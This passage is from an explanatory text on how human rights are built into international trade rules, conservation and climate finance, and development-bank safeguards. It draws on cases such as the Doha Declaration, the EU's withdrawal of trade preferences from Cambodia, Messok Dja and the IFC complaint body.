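
Article XX and the diamond waiver left the ordinary rules of trade unchanged, but a rights claim changed them in the dispute over patents and medicines. TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to protect patents, including those on medicines, for 20 years. It also permits compulsory licences, under which a government lets someone else make a patented product without the owner's consent, provided the owner is paid.

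By the late 1990s a year of HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 in rich countries, and most people with HIV lived in countries where almost nobody could pay that. When South Africa passed a law to obtain cheaper medicines, 39 drug companies sued. They dropped the case in April 2001 after protests in many countries.

That November, WTO ministers meeting in Doha declared that members can and should interpret TRIPS in a way that supports public health and access to medicines for all. The declaration confirmed that each government may choose its grounds for granting compulsory licences and decide what counts as a national emergency. Campaigners had argued from the human right to health, but the declaration refers to the right of WTO members to protect public health. That right belongs to governments, so a patient whose government does nothing cannot invoke it.

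Governments did use this freedom. In a 2018 article in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues counted 100 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which governments issued compulsory licences or similar orders, or took steps towards them. Brazil won price cuts on HIV drugs just by threatening to issue a compulsory licence, and in 2007 it issued one for the drug efavirenz.

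The declaration left a problem for countries without drug factories. Under TRIPS, goods made under a compulsory licence had to be mainly for the domestic market, so a foreign factory with such a licence could export only a limited part of its output. In August 2003 members waived this limit for exports to countries that could not make the medicine themselves. They agreed in 2005 to turn the waiver into a permanent amendment, which took effect in January 2017 after two-thirds of them had accepted it.

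The only medicines exported under this system were HIV drugs that the Canadian company Apotex sent to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009. In 2021 Bolivia notified the WTO that it wanted COVID-19 vaccines from another Canadian company, but none were delivered. Few companies want to go through this process for one small order, because the importing government has to notify the WTO, the exporting government has to license a stated quantity, and the manufacturer has to make the product distinguishable from the original.

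The amendment may have value despite its low use. India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so its factories could export many older HIV drugs without special permission. Patent owners also licensed some newer drugs voluntarily, perhaps partly because governments had other options. Still, one completed case gives countries little reason to rely on the system in an emergency.

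During the next emergency, COVID-19, India and South Africa proposed a broad waiver covering patents, trade secrets and other intellectual property for vaccines, tests and treatments. They made the proposal in October 2020. In June 2022, when the world had more vaccine than it could use, ministers adopted a far narrower decision. It gave eligible developing countries more freedom, for five years, to use COVID-19 vaccine patents and export the resulting vaccines. By February 2024 no government had notified the WTO that it had used the decision, and members had failed to agree on extending it to tests and treatments.

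Of these measures, the Doha Declaration seems to have had the most effect, even though it changed the least legal text. A government could use it at home on its own, and could also use it as a threat in price negotiations. The later measures required a buyer, a seller and a manufacturer to go through a new procedure together, usually against the wishes of the patent owner.

### Labour standards and the Singapore decision

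Developing countries led the campaign to change the medicine rules. But many of them wanted the WTO to stay out of labour standards, and they largely succeeded at the 1996 Singapore meeting, where ministers left the subject to the ILO.

Their argument was about competition. Poor countries can sell clothes and shoes abroad because their wages are low, and their wages are low mainly because their workers have less machinery, training and choice of jobs. If importing countries could impose tariffs over working conditions, domestic firms losing sales would be the first to complain. Officials would have trouble distinguishing concern for foreign workers from concern for local profits. The Singapore declaration therefore stated that nobody should question the comparative advantage of low-wage developing countries.

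Supporters of a labour clause could reply that the core standards prohibit forced labour, child labour and discrimination, and protect the freedom to form unions, but set no minimum wage. This answers the charge that the standards themselves are protectionist. The reply is less convincing about enforcement, because somebody has to choose which country to accuse, and a government is likely to hear more from its own steelworkers than from garment workers on another continent. President Clinton increased the suspicion of protectionism at the WTO's Seattle meeting in 1999, when he suggested that labour standards should eventually carry trade sanctions.

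The ILO can investigate and criticise, but it has no tariff preferences to withhold. Its strongest power is to recommend that members take action against a country that ignores its findings. It first used that power in 2000, 81 years after it was founded, against Myanmar over forced labour.

Rich countries continued to put labour and human rights clauses into their own trade agreements and tariff schemes. Keeping labour out of the WTO therefore did not free developing countries from such conditions, and they lost the chance to write common rules for these clauses. A small exporting country has much less influence when negotiating with the EU or the United States than in the WTO, where decisions require consensus.

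### Do human rights clauses reduce repression?

Political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton published the best-known study of these clauses in 2005. It covered preferential trade agreements, which give selected countries better terms than other trading partners get, including one-sided schemes in which a rich country lowers its tariffs without asking for the same in return. Some of these agreements only mention human rights, while under others a member can lose benefits for violating them. She expected only the enforceable kind to reduce repression, because a ruler who values repression has little reason to give it up for a declaration but might do so to keep access to a market.

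Her cases include Rwanda, where the army killed people while clearing a refugee camp in 1995. The European Community suspended payments under its trade and aid agreement until the government agreed to prosecute those responsible. The case supports her argument about pressure, although the European Community withheld aid rather than tariff savings.

For the statistical analysis, she scored 176 states between 1976 and 2002 on a five-level scale of political terror, using Amnesty International's reports on killings, torture, disappearances and detention without charge. Her main model had 2,244 observations, each covering one country in one year. She used it to test whether membership in an enforceable agreement was associated with less repression the following year, controlling for earlier repression, democracy, income, trade and several other factors.

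Membership in trade agreements with enforceable human rights clauses modestly reduced repression. It lowered the odds of a more repressive score by about 22 per cent. For a government at the second-worst level, it raised the chance of improvement the next year by about 6 percentage points, from just under 50 per cent. Human rights treaties and unenforceable clauses had no statistically significant effect.

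The evidence that enforceable clauses are associated with less repression is better than the evidence that enforceability is the reason. In her main model, the coefficient for unenforceable clauses was −0.265, slightly larger than the −0.255 for enforceable ones, though less precisely estimated. With her other two measures of repression, the coefficients were somewhat larger for enforceable clauses.

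*The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited* (Spilker and Böhmelt 2013) raised a more basic objection. A government that expects to torture people has good reason to avoid an agreement that punishes torture. If only governments that already intend to behave well accept enforceable clauses, their good behaviour is not evidence that the clauses work. Hafner-Burton had considered this problem and pointed out that about 40 per cent of the states in enforceable agreements in 2002 were frequent abusers, and that repressive governments joined nearly as often as others. But she also found that democratic institutions made membership more likely, and democracy is associated with better treatment of people.

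Spilker and Böhmelt collected data on 249 agreements and 174 countries up to 2009, a total of 4,117 country-years. They could not obtain her original data, but a close reconstruction gave a similar result. They then matched each of the 1,377 country-years that had an enforceable clause with one that did not but was as similar as possible in democracy, trade and ratification of human rights treaties. After this matching, the apparent benefit of the clauses mostly disappeared.

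| Estimate | Country-years | Coefficient for enforceable clauses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner-Burton, main model | 2,244 | −0.255 | 0.12 |
| Spilker and Böhmelt, reconstruction for 1977–2002 | 2,861 | −0.377 | 0.162 |
| Their own model to 2009, before matching | 4,117 | −0.318 | 0.193 |
| After matching, clauses only | 2,754 | −0.058 | 0.250 |
| After matching, with other factors | 2,754 | −0.123 | 0.214 |

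A negative coefficient means less repression. The true value could plausibly lie up to about two standard errors above or below the estimate. For the last row this gives a range from roughly −0.54 to 0.30, which includes both zero and Hafner-Burton's −0.255. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but Spilker and Böhmelt go too far when they conclude that the clauses have no impact. Their results show that her evidence is not strong enough to establish a benefit, but they do not rule out a small one.

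Matching also adjusts only for differences that researchers can measure, and the data do not include a government's private intention to behave well, which is central to the selection argument.

One of their examples also weakens their argument. Article 2 of the EU–Egypt agreement, signed in 2001, makes respect for human rights an essential element, but they say the agreement does not mention human rights and contrast it with the EU's agreement with Chile, which has an enforceable clause. The EU has sought such clauses as a matter of policy since 1995, so a repressive partner may accept one because the EU insists, and may expect that nobody will enforce it. In that case, a clause could fail to reduce repression because the threat is empty, even without the kind of selection they describe.

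### Cambodia and the EU's new rules

The EU partly carried out its threat against Cambodia. As one of the least developed countries, Cambodia could sell everything except arms to the EU without tariffs or quotas. In November 2017 its Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party. The European Commission opened a procedure in February 2019, and a year later it decided to withdraw some of the preferences because of serious and systematic violations of political rights and the freedoms of expression and association. From August 2020 the EU charged normal tariffs on certain Cambodian garments and shoes, and on all travel goods and sugar. These goods were worth about €1 billion a year, about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU.

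The decision had little apparent political effect. In 2023 a court sentenced the opposition leader Kem Sokha to 27 years for treason, the authorities kept the main remaining opposition party out of the election, and the ruling party won 120 of 125 seats. The government may have made less visible concessions to avoid a full withdrawal, but it did not give way on the rights that had prompted the decision.

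The cost to Cambodia is harder to measure because the tariffs took effect during the pandemic, when clothing orders were falling everywhere. By 2022 its total exports were well above their 2019 level, helped by sales to the United States. This suggests that the withdrawal did not severely damage the economy, but it does not show how much Cambodia would have sold to the EU if it had kept all its preferences. A good estimate would compare the garments that lost their preferences with those that kept them, and with the same garments from competing countries. It would also have to track what happened to the workers, most of them women, whose jobs were put at risk by decisions they had no part in.

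The rules that the EU applied to Cambodia remain in force until the end of 2026. According to GSP Hub, an information site on the EU's trade preferences, countries in the standard scheme and the least developed countries must respect the principles of 15 core conventions on human and labour rights. A third arrangement, GSP+, gives vulnerable countries better market access than the standard scheme if they ratify and implement a longer list of conventions.

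A new regulation, signed on 18 June 2026, will apply from 1 January 2027. EEAS's *How the EU's GSP supports long-term stability for developing countries* (2026) counts 65 beneficiary countries with around 3.7 billion people. The regulation keeps the three arrangements but, according to EUbusiness, adds conventions to the list and creates an urgent procedure for withdrawing preferences after serious and systemic violations. A faster procedure could have mattered in Cambodia, where almost three years passed between the dissolution of the opposition party and the first new tariffs.

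The regulation also has conditions that serve the EU's own interests. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Trade* reports that the Commission will assess whether countries take back their nationals who are staying in the EU illegally, and can propose withdrawing preferences if they do not. Georgetown Law's *Linking Trade and Migration* gives the political background: only about 24 per cent of the people ordered to leave an EU country in 2024 were returned. A government that jails its critics but accepts deportation flights could now fare better than its human rights record alone would justify.

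The protection for European rice farmers is the most precise part of the new scheme. EUbusiness reports that if a country's rice exports to the EU rise far enough above their ten-year average, the EU will automatically suspend the lower tariffs for the rest of the year and set a quota for the next. But withdrawing preferences over human rights still requires the Commission to judge that the violations are serious and systemic, and to decide to act.

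## Conservation and climate finance: when partners on the ground commit the abuses

A tariff preference involves two governments, and the one that grants it can withdraw it. Conservation money passes through more organizations before it reaches a forest. An international fund or listing body approves a plan, a UN agency or national ministry manages it, and then a charity pays park guards or a company builds a dam. Local people may only ever meet the guards or the builders. If a guard beats someone, each organization above him can say, often truthfully, that supervising him was someone else's job.

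### UNDP's investigation at Messok Dja

Elephants and gorillas cross Messok Dja, a forest in the north of the Republic of Congo, to move between protected areas in that country and Cameroon. In 2017 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) started a project to make the forest a protected area. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, gave $3.1 million and UNDP added $1 million. The Congolese forest ministry formally ran the project, while the conservation charity WWF did the local work. In 2018 six communities of Baka, who traditionally hunt and gather in Messok Dja, complained to UNDP through the campaign group Survival International. They alleged that guards were beating them and keeping them out of the forest.

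UNDP's compliance unit investigates breaches of the agency's social and environmental standards. Its investigators read the project's files and spent ten days in Congo in early 2019, interviewing officials, charity staff and villagers. They also met the Baka without their Bantu neighbours, who dominate them socially, so that the Baka could speak freely.

According to UNDP's *Final Investigation Report* (2020), the testimony about violence was credible and came from government and non-governmental sources as well as from the Baka. Witnesses described guards who beat men, women and children, burned down camps and forced one Baka at gunpoint to beat another. Although the Baka were officially still allowed to use the forest, guards often turned them away and treated gathering food as poaching, which made them feel like "thieves in our own forests".

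UNDP's procedures should have caught the problem in advance. Staff must screen every project for risks, and any project that may affect indigenous peoples needs an assessment, a plan made with them, and their consent. The staff who screened this project noted that it had not been possible to consult the communities around Messok Dja. But they assumed the project would only benefit indigenous people and concluded that there was no discernible risk, so they never applied the standard that would have required them to seek consent.

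UNDP also failed to monitor WWF, although the evaluation of an earlier project in the region had recommended this in 2014. Nor did it check the project's corporate partners, which included a logging company and a palm oil company. The project document named logging roads and palm oil plantations as threats to wildlife, and UNDP's policy classed both industries as high risk. No record suggests that anyone at UNDP knowingly prioritized elephants over the Baka, so this was sidelining.

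### What WWF knew

In March 2019 BuzzFeed News reported that WWF was supporting guards who had killed, raped and tortured people in several countries. WWF commissioned an independent panel of Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, the human rights lawyer John Knox and the conservation scientist Kathy MacKinnon. In *Embedding Human Rights in Nature Conservation* (2020), they examined six countries through documents and interviews. The pandemic kept them from travelling, and they did not try to establish whether guards had committed the alleged abuses. UNDP's investigation is therefore better evidence about violence at Messok Dja, though the panel's report is more useful on WWF itself.

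WWF had heard allegations about guards near Messok Dja since at least 2016, and about guards in neighbouring Cameroon since 2008. It paid the salaries of the guards around Messok Dja and gave them bonuses for seizing weapons and ivory and for arrests that reached a prosecutor. In terms of the multitask model, the guards were rewarded for seizures but not for restraint. In 2019 a new local complaints procedure logged 31 complaints about guards, roughly 14 of which alleged physical violence.

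The panel found no evidence that WWF staff directed or took part in abuse. Its most damaging finding about their decisions concerns Salonga National Park in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where senior WWF managers decided in March 2017 to investigate reports of abuse. The investigation never happened, apparently because the managers feared resistance from the government's park authority. If that was the reason, their inaction was closer to an override than anything UNDP did at Messok Dja, since they knew of the reports and chose to avoid a dispute rather than investigate.

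WWF's structure made it harder to keep track of who was responsible. National branches such as WWF Germany and WWF US are legally independent and raised much of the money, while WWF International in Switzerland was responsible for the African offices. Eight people did the work in the Republic of Congo. Pillay and her colleagues found that big outside donors had passed their human rights requirements down this chain to local offices without making sure the budget covered the cost of meeting them.

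| Link in the chain at Messok Dja | Division of work | How responsibility was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fund to UN agency | The fund paid and UNDP applied its own standards | UNDP's screening found no risk to the Baka |
| UN agency to ministry and charity | The ministry ran the project and WWF worked in the villages | UNDP did not monitor WWF |
| Ministry and charity to guards | The ministry employed the guards and WWF paid them | WWF could not discipline them, and its 2016 agreement with the ministry did not mention human rights |
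| Guards to residents | Guards decided in practice who could enter the forest | Residents had no local complaint procedure before October 2018 |

### Free, prior and informed consent

Both investigations found that the Baka had not given free, prior and informed consent. Such consent means that indigenous peoples decide without pressure, before the matter is settled and with a full understanding of it, and can refuse. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples forbids relocating them without it. For other projects on their land, the declaration requires states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, and governments and indigenous organisations disagree about whether this gives indigenous peoples a veto. Pillay and colleagues interpret the declaration strictly, as requiring consent before any such project is approved.

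The Congolese government identified Messok Dja as a possible protected area in 2011, but WWF began asking residents about it only in 2017. The consultant it sent found that Baka hid when WWF vehicles approached. The final version of his report left this out but recorded that villages on one road opposed a park because they expected more repression. Forest Peoples Programme, a rights group that WWF asked to assess the process, criticised it for presenting the park as likely or already settled.

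In June 2019, three Congolese and Gabonese organisations reported the views of 37 communities on the protected area. Three communities supported it unconditionally, 24 set conditions and 10 refused. The organisations recommended postponing the protected area and excluding the territories of the 10 communities that refused from any future version. The communities' answers were specific enough to use in drawing the area's boundary, and WWF and the government could have collected them years earlier.

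### How UNDP and WWF responded

UNDP suspended the project in March 2019. In the *Decision on SECU Case No. 0009*, published in November 2020, UNDP's head, Achim Steiner, accepted that the project had not fully taken the Baka's rights into account, and closed the project. He promised a new phase of work that could include small grants for the Baka and other communities. The investigators had recommended continuing the project with a plan that the Baka helped to write. Closing it ended UNDP's contribution to the guards' uniforms and allowances, but also the budget from which UNDP could have paid for a remedy. The *Case File SECU0009* lists no documents under its monitoring heading.

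WWF (2020) embraced the panel's 79 recommendations. It later published an external assessment of its progress up to March 2024. *Excusing conservation wrongs* (Rainforest Foundation UK, 2020), a joint statement by advocacy groups, objected that the panel had described years of failure without assigning blame. The objection is fair about individuals, but the panel did name the responsible offices. For instance, it held WWF International responsible for the faulty consent process at Messok Dja.

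The University of Arizona's *Messok Dja* still listed the protected area as under consideration in October 2024. Another charity, African Parks, manages Odzala-Kokoua National Park, just to the south. It too has acknowledged abuses against the Baka, according to Rainforest Foundation UK's *African Parks reconnaît de multiples violations des droits humains*.

### The conservation bodies' case

Conservation organisations argue that destroying nature also violates rights. In 2022 the UN General Assembly recognised a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. At Messok Dja, two commercial logging concessions cover the forest, and companies hold mining permits in the area. UNDP's investigators thought habitat loss from logging was the most likely reason elephants were destroying farmers' crops. Stopping the protected area would leave the forest with the loggers rather than return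 it to the Baka.

That is a strong argument for protecting the forest, but it doesn't show that the Baka have to stay out. The investigators cite research in which forests managed by local communities lost fewer trees than strictly protected ones. Such comparisons can mislead, because remote forests are under less pressure whoever manages them, and tree cover is a poor measure of how elephants are faring, since poachers can kill them without felling trees. But the Baka told the investigators that they wanted to help keep poachers out. Few people know the forest better, and they are unlikely to help guards who beat them.

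### Who decides on World Heritage

UNESCO's World Heritage List brings a site prestige and tourists, and governments compete to get their sites on it. Governments nominate sites in their own territory, advisory bodies assess whether each site has outstanding universal value and adequate protection, and a committee of 21 member states decides which to list. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) assesses the natural sites. The committee can ignore the advisory bodies' recommendations. Since 2019 its guidelines have told governments to show, "as appropriate", that indigenous peoples have given free, prior and informed consent.

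In July 2021, the World Heritage Committee considered Thailand's third nomination of the Kaeng Krachan forests, where Indigenous Karen people accused the authorities of driving them from their land. In June, UN Special Rapporteurs (2021) had written to the committee about the allegations. Three days before the decision, they publicly asked it to wait (OHCHR, *Thailand*, 2021). IUCN also advised deferring the listing until the Karen had consented, Thai PBS World reported. The Thai government denied the harassment and accused the rapporteurs of gross inaccuracies. However, Thailand's Supreme Administrative Court had ruled in 2018 that park officials acted unlawfully when they burned Karen homes in 2011.

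The committee listed the forests despite the objections. Radio Free Asia's *UNESCO Adds Thai Park to World Heritage List, Amid Karen Rights Concerns* (2021) gives the vote as 12 to 9. That is short of the two-thirds majority the World Heritage Convention requires, so the vote may have been on a step towards the decision rather than the listing itself. The members had written objections from their own adviser and from the UN's human rights experts, which is good evidence that the committee knowingly set rights aside. But a delegate who believed Thailand's account would not have thought it was doing so.

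Deferral had given the committee some influence, because Thailand wanted the listing. Once a site is on the list, the committee can ask for reports, declare it in danger or remove it, but it has very rarely removed one. Ngorongoro in Tanzania has been on the list since 1979. Maasai herders live there, many of them from families that the colonial government moved out of the neighbouring Serengeti in 1959 with a promise that they could stay in Ngorongoro. The committee and its advisers repeatedly named the growing numbers of people and livestock among the threats to the site.

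In 2022 Tanzania began moving residents of Ngorongoro to Msomera, a village about 600 kilometres away. The government called this voluntary. UN human rights experts warned that its plans for Ngorongoro and neighbouring Loliondo could displace close to 150,000 Maasai without their consent. Human Rights Watch, which interviewed nearly 100 people, reported in 2024 that the authorities had cut back schools and health services in Ngorongoro, making it harder to stay. UNESCO told its critics that it had never asked for the Maasai to be displaced. That may well be true, but a government that wants to move people can still cite years of expert concern about overcrowding. After large protests in August 2024, President Samia Suluhu Hassan set up two commissions, one on the land dispute and one on the relocation.

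### Carbon credits and the Barro Blanco dam

In climate finance, too, it can be unclear who is responsible for abuses. The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn carbon credits and sell them to richer countries. In 2011 its board registered Barro Blanco, a hydroelectric dam in western Panama whose reservoir would flood land belonging to the indigenous Ngäbe people. The rules required the developer to consult local stakeholders, and an auditor hired by the developer checked that it had done so. Ngäbe communities said nobody had properly consulted them. The board left human rights to the host government and had no procedure for complaints after registration.

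Panama withdrew its approval of the dam as a carbon project in October 2016, after years of protest. By then the dam was finished and its reservoir was filling. European and Central American development banks had lent the money to build the dam, so losing the carbon credits cost the owner some income but did not restore the flooded land.

The Paris Agreement's replacement for the Clean Development Mechanism, set up under Article 6.4, has stricter rules. In May 2024 its Supervisory Body adopted a procedure that lets people affected by a project appeal against the body's decisions, such as registering the project, or file a grievance about harm. Since October 2024 developers have also had to use an assessment tool that covers human rights and indigenous peoples, and outside auditors check the results.

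The Ngäbe could have used both routes, and an appeal in 2011 might have come before most of the concrete was poured. But the mechanism can only withhold credits, so it has little power over a dam that banks will finance without credits. It has more power over a project that depends on carbon income, such as one that distributes cooking stoves. Developers also still choose and pay the auditors, which gives auditors a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

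### Bio-CLIMA in Nicaragua

The Green Climate Fund was in a better position in Nicaragua because it had not yet paid out any money. In November 2020 its board approved about $64 million for Bio-CLIMA, a project to reduce deforestation in the country's Caribbean region. The money was to go through the Central American Bank for Economic Integration, which had also lent to Barro Blanco. Armed settlers had been attacking indigenous communities in the region for years, and the government that would carry out the project had failed to stop them.

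In June 2021 people from the affected communities complained to the fund's Independent Redress Mechanism, an office comparable to the World Bank's Inspection Panel. They argued that the planners had not obtained their consent and that the project could make the violence worse. Investigators found that the fund had breached its own policies, including those on consultation and consent. In March 2024 the fund ended the project before paying out any of the money.

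The fund said it ended Bio-CLIMA because the bank had not met its obligations under the agreement, so the complaint was not the official cause. But the complaint probably mattered a good deal, because it put the failures on record and made the board discuss them while the money was still unspent. The complainants avoided a project they feared, but the settlers remained, and the $64 million would not go to protecting the forest.

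### A treaty that lets the public complain

In all these cases, human rights were added to a system that governments had built for another purpose, but the Aarhus Convention of 1998 included them from the start. It covers mainly Europe and Central Asia, and it gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court over them. The duties fall on governments, so an authority cannot excuse itself by blaming a contractor.

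Any individual or organisation can complain to the convention's compliance committee, even if they are not a victim or a citizen of the country concerned. Its nine members serve as independent experts, and environmental groups can nominate candidates. In 2010 the committee found that court costs in the United Kingdom were prohibitively expensive for people bringing environmental cases. In 2013 the government capped the costs that a losing claimant in such cases in England and Wales would normally have to pay, at £5,000 for an individual. The committee's finding was not the only reason for the change, because the European Commission was also suing the United Kingdom over these costs.

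Under the convention, an authority must take due account of what the public says but can still approve the project, so the Baka would not have had a veto. The committee's findings also go to a meeting of the member states, which normally endorses them by consensus. In 2017 the European Union objected to endorsing a finding that it gave the public too little access to its courts, and the states postponed the matter for four years, during which the EU changed its rules.

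Belarus, by contrast, dissolved the environmental group Ecohome in 2021, after the group had complained to the committee. The other members voted to suspend Belarus's special rights and privileges under the convention. Belarus withdrew the following year, and nobody can complain to the committee about what it has done since.

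## Development banks: safeguards and complaint bodies

A development bank can write protections into its contract with a government or company and stop paying if the borrower ignores them, since the borrower is usually waiting for the next instalment. Belarus, by contrast, could end its residents' right to complain by leaving a treaty. The World Bank lends to governments, and its private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), lends to companies or buys shares in them. Both have safeguard policies, which are their own rules for preventing the projects they fund from harming people and the environment. Each also has a complaint body, which hears from people harmed by its projects and investigates whether the institution followed those rules.

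### From a right to a loan condition

Suppose a government borrows money from the World Bank for a road that will run through 200 houses. The bank's safeguard policy requires the government to count the households, consult them and compensate them at the cost of replacing what they lose, normally before it takes the land. Staff don't have to judge whether the government respects the right to adequate housing, which international law recognises. An engineer can check the required steps without giving an opinion on the government, which suits a bank whose founding treaty bans political activity. The drawback is that residents cannot get a harm investigated unless they can tie it to one of the bank's rules.

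World Bank staff give each project one of four risk ratings, which determines how much the borrower has to assess and how closely staff will supervise. The borrower then agrees to a plan of commitments with deadlines, which forms part of the loan agreement. IFC does much the same with companies, using its own performance standards. If staff misjudge the risk at the start, they may not apply the safeguards a project needs. At Messok Dja, UNDP's staff saw no risk to the Baka and so never applied the rules on consent.

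| Stage | Who does the work | Who can stop or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk screening | Bank staff | Staff, by rating the risk too low |
| Loan conditions | Bank staff and the borrower | The borrower, by refusing the terms, or the Board, by rejecting the loan |
| Supervision | The borrower reports and staff check | Management, which decides whether to suspend payments |
| Complaint | Affected people | The complaint body, by finding the complaint ineligible |
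| Investigation | The complaint body | For World Bank projects, the Board, which has to approve it |
| Response | Management writes an action plan | The Board, which has to approve the plan |
| Remedy | Management and the borrower | Either of them, by not acting or not paying |

Many people never file a complaint. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), which the banks' boards commissioned, notes that borrowers do not have to tell residents that the complaint bodies exist. Residents may not even know which bank is paying for a project such as a road.

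### The Inspection Panel and the ombudsman

Protests against the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river led the World Bank to create the Inspection Panel in 1993. Its three members investigate whether Bank staff followed the Bank's policies and whether a breach caused harm, but they do not judge the borrower. They need the Board's approval to investigate, and they may report what went wrong but not recommend remedies. Management writes the action plan and reports to the Board twice a year on its own progress, most recently in the Inspection Panel's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). Since 2020 the Panel has had a limited power to verify that work. The Panel first recommended using this power in the year to June 2025, for a project in Togo, according to its *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

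The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), created in 1999, handles complaints about IFC and about MIGA, the World Bank Group's insurer of private investments. It can mediate between residents and the company or investigate whether IFC broke its own policies. It decides for itself whether to investigate and can begin without a complaint. It also recommends remedies and monitors what IFC does about them. IFC can ask the Board to review a decision to investigate, but CAO's policy forbids the Board to judge the merits of the complaint at that point, according to The Diplomat's *Will the World Bank's IFC Uphold or Destroy Its Internal Watchdog's Independence* (2023).

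The Task Force judged both bodies effective overall but found the Panel harder to reach. In the year to June 2026, CAO had 46 open cases and a budget of $15.2 million. The Panel had 10 open cases and the separate office that mediates World Bank disputes had four, and their combined budget was $10.2 million. CAO's simpler admission rules probably explain part of the difference in caseload.

### How many complaints end in remedy

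The Panel had received 186 complaints by May 2026, according to Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). That is about six a year. The Panel has investigated only a minority of these complaints. In the year to June 2025, it processed eight new requests and registered six.

CAO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 45 new complaints in the same year, almost twice as many as the year before. CAO ruled on the eligibility of 39 and accepted 12, or 31 per cent. The rate was low partly because 18 of the rejected complaints repeated earlier ones about the same project. Without those, CAO accepted 12 of 21, or 57 per cent.

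Remedy is harder to count. CAO closed 18 cases that year, five of them after the company and the complainants had carried out a mediated agreement. One mediation, over a port expansion in Togo, restored the livelihoods of 90 people. Seven cases ended before any investigation, four at the appraisal stage and three earlier. The other six closed after CAO had monitored IFC's action plan. Those six closures do not necessarily mean that IFC kept its commitments, because CAO also closes such cases when there is no reasonable expectation that IFC will do more.

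IFC had included 88 per cent of CAO's recommendations in its action plans, but had fully carried out only 17 per cent of its commitments on particular projects. The second figure should rise, since some of the plans were recent. It is still the better measure of remedy, because complainants gain nothing from a recommendation that IFC accepts but does not act on.

People who went through mediation were fairly satisfied. The Task Force cites CAO surveys on 23 disputes between 2017 and 2024, in which companies and residents rated the process and its results roughly 7 to 8 out of 10, and campaign groups rated them 5 to 7. Both sides had agreed to talk in these disputes, so the scores can't be applied to cases that went to investigation.

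Complaints may also affect later lending. The political scientist Mark Buntaine reported in 2015 that the World Bank became less likely to approve environmentally risky projects in countries where people had filed complaints. Bank staff may have learned to avoid harm, or they may have learned to avoid countries with active campaigners. In the second case, other citizens of those countries lost projects they might have wanted.

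### Tata Mundra and Jam v. IFC

IFC lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant at Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat, India. The loan agreement required the company, a subsidiary of Tata Power, to follow an environmental and social plan, and it allowed IFC to withdraw its support if the company did not. In 2011 fishing communities complained to CAO that warm water from the plant was reducing their catch and that coal dust was spoiling the fish they dried.

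CAO's 2013 audit found significant gaps in IFC's review and supervision of the plant's risks. IFC disputed much of the audit and responded largely with further studies. CAO kept the case open until 2025. When it stopped monitoring, it noted that IFC had not adequately addressed the findings and that the complaints about health, livelihoods and the environment remained unresolved.

A group of farmers and fishermen sued IFC in Washington in 2015. IFC claimed immunity under a 1945 American law that gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity was close to absolute in 1945, but a 1976 law removed it for some commercial activities. IFC argued that the 1945 version still protected it. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one. The court held that "same" meant the immunity governments have today, so people could sue an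 organisation over commercial activity with a close enough connection to the United States.

The Supreme Court left it to the lower courts to decide whether this case had such a connection. They asked where the conduct on which the claim was based had taken place. The villagers pointed to decisions that IFC had made at its Washington headquarters, but a district court in 2020 and an appeals court in 2021 found that it had taken place in India, where the company had built and run the plant. In April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. No court ruled on whether IFC was responsible for the damage.

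This test makes a development bank very hard to sue, because nearly everything it funds happens abroad. The 2019 ruling may still have given IFC a reason to settle other claims. In 2024 IFC settled with families in Honduras who had sued over a violent land conflict around Dinant, an agribusiness company it had financed. The Task Force also credits complaint bodies with supporting the banks' legal immunities, presumably because judges are more comfortable turning away people who can complain somewhere else.

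### Bridge International Academies

The power to withdraw from a project did little for the fishing communities at Mundra. In Kenya, IFC's use of a similar power made a remedy harder to arrange. IFC had invested $13.5 million in Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-fee private schools. In 2018 a Kenyan rights group complained to CAO on behalf of parents and teachers about working conditions and safety. While following up the complaint, CAO's staff heard reports that teachers had sexually abused pupils, and in September 2020 CAO opened an investigation on its own initiative.

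IFC sold its stake in Bridge in March 2022, while CAO was still investigating. CAO found that IFC had not considered the risk of child sexual abuse when it invested and had not dealt with it properly afterwards. By the time the Board approved an action plan in March 2024, IFC had no shares in Bridge and little influence over it.

The dispute was then about who owed the survivors a remedy. IFC usually presses the client to repair the harm, which doesn't work with a former client. IFC eventually agreed to pay for a survivors' programme itself, in the Kenyan counties where Bridge operates or used to operate. Campaign groups objected that the programme offered services such as counselling but no individual compensation. Services have the advantage that a child may not have to prove a legal claim to receive them, but money would have let survivors decide what they needed.

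In March 2026, six years after CAO's staff heard the first reports, the Task Force still listed the action plan as in progress. Since 2024, IFC has adopted a policy on leaving investments responsibly and an interim policy on remedies. These could help in the next such case if staff work out before a sale what IFC still owes the people harmed.

### REGROW

A complaint is more likely to affect a project while the bank still has money to withhold. In 2017 the World Bank approved $150 million for REGROW, a project to develop tourism in southern Tanzania's national parks. In 2023 villagers near Ruaha National Park complained to the Panel with the help of the Oakland Institute, an American campaign group. They alleged that rangers had killed and beaten people and seized cattle, and that the government was planning evictions.

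The Board authorised an investigation. In April 2024 the Bank suspended payments, saying it had received information suggesting breaches of its policies. The government later asked it to cancel the project, which ended that November. The Panel's members concluded that conservation projects are risky when they restrict people's access to natural resources. UNDP's investigators had reported a similar risk at Messok Dja in 2020.

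The suspension is good evidence that a complaint can affect lending, although campaigners were also lobbying the Bank directly. The suspension came more than six years after the Bank approved the loan. Cancelling the project also removed much of the Bank's influence over the park authority. The villagers still had to live beside the rangers, and when the Board approved an action plan in April 2025, the Bank no longer had a REGROW payment to withhold if the government ignored the plan.

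### Do strict rules send borrowers elsewhere?

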